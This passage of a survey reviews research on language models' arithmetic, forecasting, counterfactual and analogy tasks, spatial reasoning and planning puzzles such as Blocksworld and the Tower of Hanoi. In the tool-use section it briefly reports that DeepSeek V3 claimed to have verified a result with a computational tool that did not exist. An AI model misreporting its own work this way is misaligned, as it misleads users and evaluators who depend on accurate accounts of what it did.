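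### Working it out or calling a calculator

A model can multiply numbers correctly by giving the answer immediately, writing out the working as text, or passing the numbers to a calculator or a short program. The first two methods test the model's own arithmetic, while the third tests whether it uses a tool when it needs one, enters the right numbers and copies the result.

Tools remove most of the difficulty. With code execution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro largely avoided the decline that Bie and colleagues saw on long additions. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its output.

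Outsiders cannot always tell which process a commercial model used. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators and saw no sign in the reasoning that they had, but could not rule it out, so they treat the models' scores as upper limits. Models can also misreport what they did. In *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have checked its result with a computational tool that did not exist. Hidden tools probably do not explain GPT-5's results, though. With a calculator, it would hardly have needed so many reasoning tokens, and it would probably have scored higher with minimal reasoning.

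### Writing a time series as text

Forecasting depends less on exact arithmetic than multiplication does. A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, and the task is to predict the next values. This resembles predicting the next token, so in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the series as a string of digits, with no instructions, and let it continue the string.

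They first scaled the values so that most were of a convenient size, then fixed the number of decimal places and dropped the decimal points. With two decimal places, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes:

```
1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0
```

The spaces force GPT-3's tokeniser to give each digit its own token. Without them, changing one digit can change how the whole number is split, so two nearly equal values may be represented by very different tokens. Meta's LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into single digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

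The researchers had the model continue each series about 20 times. The median of the continuations at each step served as the forecast, and their spread showed how uncertain it was. To score the whole spread, they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the share of continuations at or below z, y is the actual value, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and an inaccurate forecast scores worse if it is also confident. If half the continuations predict 10, half predict 12, and the actual value is 12, the score is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. If all of them had predicted 10, the score would have been 2.

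GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three collections of time series, compared with standard statistical methods and neural networks trained on the data. They did even better on measures that take uncertainty into account. The models may have seen some of these series in training, since some are public and one, a record of monthly airline passengers, is a standard textbook example. Gruver and colleagues also tested series too recent to be in the training data and report that the method still worked well.

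### Why GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3

GPT-4 had a clearly higher CRPS than GPT-3 on the eight series in one of these collections. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's new tokeniser, which groups digits in threes. This made it hard to feed the model an unbroken stream of single digits, the format that had suited GPT-3. *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (2024) still used spaced digits with GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo.

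They also suspect that training with human feedback is a cause, since it can make a model's probabilities less reliable. An assistant benefits from settling on one good answer, but a forecaster has to spread its predictions as widely as the data warrant. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 support this explanation, because they generally forecast worse than the versions without chat training, which use the same tokeniser.

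GPT-4 did well on artificial series without noise and was more consistent than GPT-3 at combining two patterns, such as a trend and a cycle, so its decline was not a general loss of skill with numbers. It resembles the decline in chess, where chat models played worse than a model that just continued game records.

### How much of forecasting is copying?

Many time series repeat, so a model can forecast them by copying. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the obvious next value is 1.0, and Gruver and colleagues point out that predicting it takes no knowledge of arithmetic or time series. Language models tend strongly to repeat text, which is usually a fault in prose but helps them forecast these series. A program that replays the last cycle is therefore a better baseline for seasonal data than random guessing.

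Copying does not explain everything GPT-3 did. It continued both the growth and the yearly cycle in the airline series, although familiarity with the series may have helped. On artificial series generated from formulas, it clearly beat two standard forecasting methods overall, but had more trouble with exponential growth and combined patterns. Gruver and colleagues argue that language models tend to produce continuations that follow simple rules. This tendency would explain both copying and steady growth, and would extend to series the model had never seen.

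GPT-4 was less successful at identifying those rules than at continuing the numbers. When Gruver and colleagues showed it the code for several formulas and asked which had produced a series, it did better than chance if it reasoned step by step. In ChildPlay, by contrast, models could explain games they played badly.

Tan and colleagues raised a different objection in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). They examined three forecasting systems that other researchers had built around a pretrained language model and trained on the data. The forecasts were usually as good or better when the language model was removed or replaced with a simple layer. This is strong evidence against those designs, but it does not directly contradict the GPT-3 result, because GPT-3 was not trained on the series and had no other component that could have produced the forecasts.

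## Familiar tasks with changed rules or names

A correct answer to 27 + 62 is weak evidence that a model can add, because its training data probably contained that sum or many like it. Testers can make memory less useful by changing a convention, such as the use of base 10, while keeping the method of solution the same. Researchers call the altered version a counterfactual task.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. In the ones column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer in base 9 is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9. Someone who understands carrying only has to change when to carry, but a model that reproduces familiar sums will write 89.

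### Eleven altered tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, each in a usual and an altered form. The arithmetic task was two-digit addition in several bases. In the spatial task, the model read the compass directions of three objects and gave their coordinates, first on a normal map and then with the directions swapped or rotated. In the drawing task, it wrote a program to draw an object such as a house or a cake, either upright or turned, without the programming language's rotation function. Other tasks included Python with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0, chords on a retuned guitar, and English sentences with the words in a different order.

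A model can also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier control question to each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that puts 20 after 18 is following the rule. For the drawings, they also asked for a line at the top of the canvas, and this line should move when the picture turns.

The table gives percentage scores for prompts that told the models to think step by step. The "check" columns give scores on the control questions.

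| Task | GPT-3.5 | Check | GPT-4 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 10 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Addition, base 8 | 12.6 | 96.5 | 60.2 | 98 |
| Addition, base 9 | 9.8 | 77 | 38.6 | 90 |
| Addition, base 11 | 2.7 | 56 | 56.5 | 91 |
| Addition, base 16 | 17.7 | 95.5 | 74.0 | 100 |
| Three objects, normal map | 82 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| North and south swapped | 66 | 89 | 71 | 100 |
| East and west swapped | 36 | 88 | 23 | 100 |
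| Map turned 180° | 29 | 78 | 9 | 100 |
| Drawing, upright | 46 | 99 | 86 | 100 |
| Drawing, upside down | 7 | 62 | 51 | 99 |
| Drawing, turned 90° | 5 | 43 | 47 | 87 |

GPT-4 kept more of its accuracy than GPT-3.5 did in arithmetic and drawing, but did worse than GPT-3.5 on two of the altered maps. It answered every control question about the maps correctly, so it could state the new directions even when it failed to apply them.

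For chess, the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. In ordinary chess, a knight often goes to f3 on its first move, but a knight that starts on f1 cannot reach f3 in one move. GPT-4 was substantially worse at judging openings from the altered position. The task tests knowledge of the rules rather than playing strength, and because the answer is yes or no, a model can get many questions right by guessing.

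When GPT-4 had to draw objects upside down, its scores from human judges fell. For objects with a normal way up, the judges counted a drawing as correct only if its orientation was right, and the score fell from 93% to 44%. GPT-4 often left the house and the penguin upright. For objects with no normal way up, the score still fell from 76% to 58%, so the drawings themselves were also worse.

### Reciting, reasoning or a harder task

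Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. The best evidence is that performance fell less under common alternatives than under rare ones. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. In the map task, performance fell least when north and south were swapped, possibly because some plotting software has a vertical axis that points down.

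But the scores mostly stayed above chance, which pure recitation would not explain. Guessing would not get 39% of base-9 sums right. When GPT-4 was first shown 16 solved examples, its base-9 score rose to 88.4% and its base-8 score to 99.9%. Sixteen examples could hardly have taught it addition from nothing, so it must already have had much of the skill. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

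The map scores should be compared with the score a model would get by ignoring the changed rule, rather than with random guessing. A model that ignores a swap of east and west still places objects to the north and south correctly, which would be about half of them. GPT-4 placed 57% of objects correctly after that swap, so it may barely have used the new rule. When the map turned 180°, ignoring the change would have put every object in the wrong place, but GPT-4 placed 36% correctly. That score is poor, but it is better evidence of some ability to adapt.

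The altered tasks may also be inherently harder. A model could solve a base-9 sum by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the answer back, but it could make a mistake at each extra step. Accuracy in base 9 fell from 39% on two-digit numbers to 15% on four-digit ones. A constant error rate per column would produce the same drop, since 39% of 39% is 15%. Accuracy fell faster in bases 11 and 16.

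Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks if rushed, but could solve them given enough time. They did not test this. GPT-4 also did worse on an altered language task: when the researchers rearranged the words of English sentences, its accuracy at finding the main subject and verb fell from 76% to between 66% and 70%.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The missing comparison with people came from a dispute about letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types. The psychologists concluded that it appeared to have an emergent ability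 to reason by analogy, meaning that nobody had directly trained it to do so.

The puzzles use the most familiar sequence in English, so critics changed it. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) introduced an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger test in which they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places or replaced the letters with symbols. The prompt always included the whole alphabet. Suppose e and m trade places:

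```
a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z
```

Now a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l becomes i j k e. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one.

Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and compared them with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the alphabets. In the harder puzzles, the second string also differed from the first, for example by using numbers, repeating letters or running backwards.

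| Extra differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did worst with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those results tell us little about the effect of familiarity. GPT-3's score for puzzles with one extra difference is flattering because it leaves out the symbol puzzles, which GPT-3 was no longer available to attempt.

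On the simplest puzzles, with the normal alphabet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that training beyond plain text completion may be responsible. Chat training may also have caused the declines in chess and forecasting.

### Counting letters and running code

The models generally passed Lewis and Mitchell's control questions, which asked for the letter before or after a given one. But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), a reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, offered another explanation for the failures. It argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are bad at counting, so a model could understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

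They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. One puzzle used a shuffled alphabet that contained these two stretches:

```
position   3  4  5  6  7  8       12 13 14 15 16 17
letter     k  w  b  f  z  t        q  a  h  v  g  m
```

In the example pair, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, which showed v at position 15 and m at position 17, counting from zero. It then moved two places along from f, at position 6, to t, at position 8, and correctly answered k w b t. The program supplied the positions, but GPT-4 had to decide to look them up and recognise the rule.

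With code, GPT-4 got 20 of 60 puzzles wrong when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when they were two steps apart, which was statistically indistinguishable from how people did. Without code, it did significantly worse. A second invented alphabet gave almost the same results, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the published puzzles.

Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative to the intended rule, a proportion similar to that for people in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study. For example, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the change.

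However, the comparison does not isolate counting. When GPT-4 had no code, the prompt asked for only the answer. When it had code, it could also reason at length, and the researchers asked again if it declined to answer. Either change could have helped. One result does favour the counting explanation. Of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by two steps, GPT-4 solved only the one in which it used code to measure the gap.

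Counting explains less when the letters are only one step apart, since the solver just has to find the next item in a list. It also does not explain another result from Lewis and Mitchell, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on number grids with a pattern to complete. The two grids below have the same pattern, but the blank is in a different place.

```
2 3 4        2 3 4
3 4 5        3 _ 5
4 5 _        4 5 6
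```

GPT-4 scored 81.0% on digit puzzles when the blank was always in the last position, better than people at 71.5%. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions on a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the scores of GPT-4 or people. GPT-4 probably did worse when the blank moved because only a blank at the end turns the puzzle into ordinary text continuation.

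The evidence therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find many of the rules in an unfamiliar alphabet, so its earlier scores understated its ability. Lewis and Mitchell showed that its success depended on the format of the puzzle in ways that people's did not. Neither study tested a model with reasoning training.

### Longer directions and nonsense words

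McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *DecompSR*, included reasoning models and separated several possible causes of failure. Their program generates short stories about where objects are, such as "B is directly below A" and "C is above and to the right of B", then asks where C is in relation to A. Writing each sentence as a step across and a step up gives the answer:

(0, −1) + (1, 1) = (1, 0)

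C is directly to the right of A. The program can change the number of steps, the order of the sentences, the names of the objects or the words for directions without changing anything else.

The first four columns of results below come from a test that varied only the number of steps. The stories were in English, with the sentences in random order, and the models saw five solved examples. In the last two columns, invented words replaced the words for directions. Scores are in percent.

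| Steps | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o4-mini | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 37 | 51 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 65 | 83 | 14 | 38 |
| 5 | 12 | 29 | 21 | 65 | 14 | 34 |
| 10 | 12 | 21 | 4 | 52 | 10 | 26 |

There are eight possible answers, so guessing would be right about one time in eight if all were equally common. GPT-3.5's accuracy was close to this after a few steps. The drops in accuracy in the first four columns come from longer problems, with no change of rules or names, so they resemble the decline in multiplication more than the failures in base 9.

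The 4% score for o1 is a misleading measure of its spatial reasoning, because it often answered that the story did not contain enough information. That answer was always wrong, but it is a different error from choosing a wrong direction. o1 gave it more often when shown solved examples. Without them, it scored 47% at five steps and 10% at ten. When the sentences were also in order, those scores rose to 60% and 39%.

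The models had to work out the nonsense words without a dictionary, by comparing stories that used them with English versions. Nonsense words for directions lowered scores far more than nonsense names for objects, which had little effect. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 37% even when the story had only one step, so long chains of reasoning were not the only problem.

The lessons also contained errors. In the prompt that McPheat and colleagues print, three of the 25 nonsense sentences contradict the meanings used in the rest. For example, "voure" means "right" in most places but once stands for the six o'clock position, which is below. Some of the drop may come from these errors. The results show that the models struggled to learn and use new words for directions, but are weaker evidence that they could not reason about space without familiar words.

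GPT-5 was the best model on the longer English stories, but its accuracy dropped significantly at 50 steps and approached guessing at 100. McPheat and colleagues also asked models to translate the stories into logical statements, leaving the reasoning to a separate program. GPT-5.1 produced statements that led to the right answer for 80% of ten-step stories and 30% of hundred-step ones, compared with 90% and 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 had no clear advantage, but it ran on its default settings, which leave reasoning off. Its errors show that a model can lose track of a long story before it does any spatial reasoning.

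### Games without meaningful names

Familiar word associations can lead a model to the wrong answer. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) tested whether models could choose a replacement for a missing tool from four objects. For example, the best choice for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap, but the options also included a plate and a fork, which people associate with glasses. GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% overall, where guessing would score 25%. Its response to the water problem stated that swimming caps keep water out, but did not conclude that one turned upside down could hold it. GPT-4o scored 74.5% overall, and 85.0% when prompted to assess each object in turn, close to the human score of 85.8%.

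Names can also give useful hints, so a stricter test removes them. Planning researchers have done this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) does the same with 35 games, including chess and draughts. It uses a formal language that states every rule as logic. For example, the rule that a square becomes blank when a player moves a piece off it might look like the first line below. Here "<=" means "if" and a question mark introduces a variable.

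```
(<= (next (square ?s blank)) (does ?player (leave ?s)))
(<= (next (term1 ?s term2)) (does ?player (term3 ?s)))
```

The second line is the same rule with its names hidden. A program that follows the logic would treat both lines the same way, but someone reading the second line can no longer guess that the rule concerns a board.

The researchers gave each model the rules and five rounds of moves, then asked for the resulting position. They replaced the names with numbered placeholders, unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of characters. The only OpenAI model they tested was GPT-OSS 120B, which is separate from the main GPT series. The table gives the percentage of positions that were completely correct.

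| Names in the rules | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9 | 73.4 |
| Numbered placeholders | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| Unrelated words | 1.4 | 52.3 |
| Random strings | 7.9 | 64.3 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild and conclude that models can reason without meaningful names. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half the positions exactly right, but GPT-OSS 120B's loss of at least three-quarters of its score was not mild. Unrelated words harmed both models most, perhaps because the words' ordinary meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

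Meaningful names also caused errors. The published rules of a trading game called *farmers* leave out two rules that common sense would suggest, such as that a player who buys one kind of goods loses the kind held before. The Gemini models applied the missing rules, so the positions they gave made sense for the game its author probably had in mind but were wrong under the rules as written.

The closest comparable evidence for newer GPT models comes from Rada and Lisý's disguised version of noughts and crosses. GPT-5.4 played it almost perfectly, though often by translating it back into the familiar game. That strategy only works when a familiar version exists, and GPT-5.4 mini's trouble with DeepSMILES suggests that it can fail even then.

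## Planning puzzles: Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. There is no opponent, but each action changes which actions are possible next, so the solver has to keep track of the situation. AI researchers studied planning long before language models existed, and they already had programs that solve such problems and programs that check the solutions.

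### A plan for three blocks

In Blocksworld, a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

```
start        goal

              A
C             B
A  B          C
```

A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (they have nothing on top), and the hand is empty. The hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another block.

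Each of these four actions has preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts it changes. In the standard definition, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) prints in full, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true.

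The order of the actions matters. Someone who begins by putting A on B gets stuck, because B then has to go onto C and A is in the way. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A checking program goes through a plan line by line, applying each action's effects if its preconditions hold and rejecting the plan if they do not. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at once because A is not clear. The program then compares the final state with the goal and accepts any plan that reaches it, unless the test requires the shortest plan.

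A solver can find a working plan without clever search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Each stage moves at most n − 1 of the n blocks, and each move takes two actions, so the plan has at most 4(n − 1) actions, or 16 for five blocks. A model that fails on five blocks either does not use this method or cannot carry it out reliably.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

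*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on this puzzle with 600 problems of three to five blocks. The prompt states the rules in English, shows one solved problem and asks for a plan for another. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 41 of the 600 problems, and GPT-4 solved 206. The original GPT-3 did worse than InstructGPT-3 in a related study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

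Other parts of PlanBench help to explain the failures. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a state and a list of legal actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right in only 191 of 600 cases, so it was losing track of the blocks even when it did not have to choose the actions. When the prompt already contained a plan for the same problem with the goals listed in a different order, GPT-4 solved 461 of 600 and InstructGPT-3 solved 467, but copying the plan would have been enough.

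Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules and replaces the words.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Attack, succumb |
| Stack, unstack | Overcome, feast |
| Clear, on the table | Province, planet |
| Hand empty, holding | Harmony, pain |
| On | Craves |

The plan above becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". The prompt defines every action by its preconditions and effects, so a planning program would process the two versions identically. With these misleading words, GPT-4 solved 26 puzzles, down from 206, and InstructGPT-3 solved 14, down from 41. When random strings replaced the misleading words, GPT-4 solved 12 and InstructGPT-3 solved 6.

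Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded on the plain version through pattern matching rather than reasoning. The drop alone does not prove this, because strange words also make the rules harder to follow, and the researchers give no human scores for the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) later provided better evidence. Its prompts included a translation of the strange words back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. If it had translated each problem and then planned as well as it did on the plain version, it would have solved about a third.

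### From GPT-4 to o1

The same study compared OpenAI's models on the two sets of 600 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved with one solved example in the prompt and with none. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model | Plain, one example | Plain, none | Mystery, one example | Mystery, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 | 1 |
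| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | – | 340 | – | 115 |
| o1-preview | – | 587 | 247 | 317 |

Planning did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Including the solved example in the prompt reduced the number of problems solved, most of all for GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 103 fewer with it than without it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues from results like these that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory instead of working them out.

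That argument fits o1-preview much less well. It solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones, while GPT-4o solved none of the disguised problems when given no example. Because Mystery Blocksworld might have been in the training data, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new version with random strings for names. On this version, o1-preview solved 224 of 600 problems, or 37%. Prior exposure to Mystery Blocksworld could explain part of the drop from 53%, but the new version also stated the rules in a formal planning language instead of English, which may also have lowered the score.

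Longer problems were much harder for o1-preview. It solved 24% of 110 plain problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The number of reasoning tokens stopped rising on the harder problems, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped the amount of reasoning in this early release, which would have lowered these scores.

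The researchers made 100 other problems impossible by adding one more condition to the goal. In the three-block example, adding "C on A" would require the blocks to form a loop. o1-preview correctly called 27% of these problems unsolvable. For 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54% it gave a full plan that could not work. With random strings for names, it recognised 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models almost never called a problem impossible, rightly or wrongly.

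Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the plain version and cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. One remedy for unreliable plans is to connect the model to a program that accepts only plans that work. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) raised the o1 models' scores this way in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, though the checking program, rather than the model, then guarantees that the plans are correct.

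### GPT-5 against planning programs

o1-preview scored close to the maximum on small plain problems, so researchers needed larger ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 45 new problems of each of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and the control of a lift. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 actions. The models received the rules in a formal language, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. They could not use tools.

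The table shows how many problems each solver got right. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replace all the names. LAMA is a widely used planning program, and Scorpion Maidu won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each program had 30 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Blocksworld (of 45) | Renamed | All eight kinds (of 360) | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
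| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall, but not on every kind of problem. It solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners, where LAMA solved 15, but only 14 problems about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to reasoning training. This is likely, since GPT-4.1 has no reasoning step, but the models also differ in other ways.

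After renaming, GPT-5 solved 152 problems, about a quarter fewer than before, so the names still helped it. But that is far above the near-zero scores of GPT-4's time. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem in disguise, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. GPT-5's reasoning is hidden, but its scores can be grouped the same way. The number of problems it solved fell by 41% on the four kinds that Gemini recognised, from 73 to 43, and by 17% on the other four, from 132 to 109. Recognising a familiar puzzle therefore cannot account for most of GPT-5's success with renamed problems.

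Matching a planner in Blocksworld is less impressive than it sounds. LAMA is a general program with no special knowledge of blocks, while Gemini often used the well-known method of first putting every block on the table. A short program written for Blocksworld could do the same with any number of blocks. Conventional planners are also much better at finding the shortest plan, and they need only one processor core.

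Researchers still use the disguised puzzle. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives models Blocksworld with meaningless names and tells them to answer "NO_PLAN" if a problem is unsolvable, so it is clear that this answer is allowed.

### How many moves the Tower of Hanoi takes

Blocksworld problems of the same size can differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to measure exactly how size affects a model's performance. The Tower of Hanoi has no such variation. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

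Let M(n) be the smallest number of moves for n disks. At some point the largest disk has to leave the first peg. It can do so only when all the other disks are on a single peg and the remaining peg is free, and getting them there takes at least M(n − 1) moves. The largest disk then moves once, and the others need another M(n − 1) moves to get back on top of it. Therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

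Adding 1 to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1). The quantity M(n) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with each disk, so it equals 2ⁿ, and

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The method follows from the same argument and requires no search.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by Apple researchers whose results drew wide press coverage, tested how reasoning models perform as puzzles get larger. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a form of Blocksworld and two other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one gap between them and have to swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent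 is also there.

The only OpenAI model was o3-mini, at medium and high effort. The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size, without tools, and a program checked every move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

All the models did well on small puzzles but worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size they solved almost none. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. In the other puzzles, it began when the solution needed far fewer moves, 24 in Checkers Jumping (four pieces of each colour) and 11 in River Crossing (three pairs). The researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

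The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, even though most were well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution methods for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to follow them. The models' performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers conclude that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

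### Would steady small errors look like a collapse?

Part of the collapse occurs because Tower of Hanoi solutions get longer with each disk. As in multiplication with more digits, a small error rate per step makes a long answer likely to be wrong. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so if every move carries the same independent risk of error, each disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeded 90% of the time would fall to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 18% and 3% with each further disk. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden breakdown, although the model makes each move as reliably as before.

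The Apple results do not quite fit this account. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50, which suggests an error rate of about one in 50 moves. At that rate, a model would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible reason. They propose that tiny inaccuracies in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier tokens relevant to the next one, add up over a long task until they push the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, and in the simplest case it reduces to

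accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Independent errors that gave 98% at length 50 would still give about 85% at 400. The formula fitted most of their results on eight kinds of repetitive task with Google's Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, though it failed completely in one case. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It does not explain why the models shortened their working-out, and they did not test any GPT model.

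### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argues that the Apple results reflect the design of the test. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

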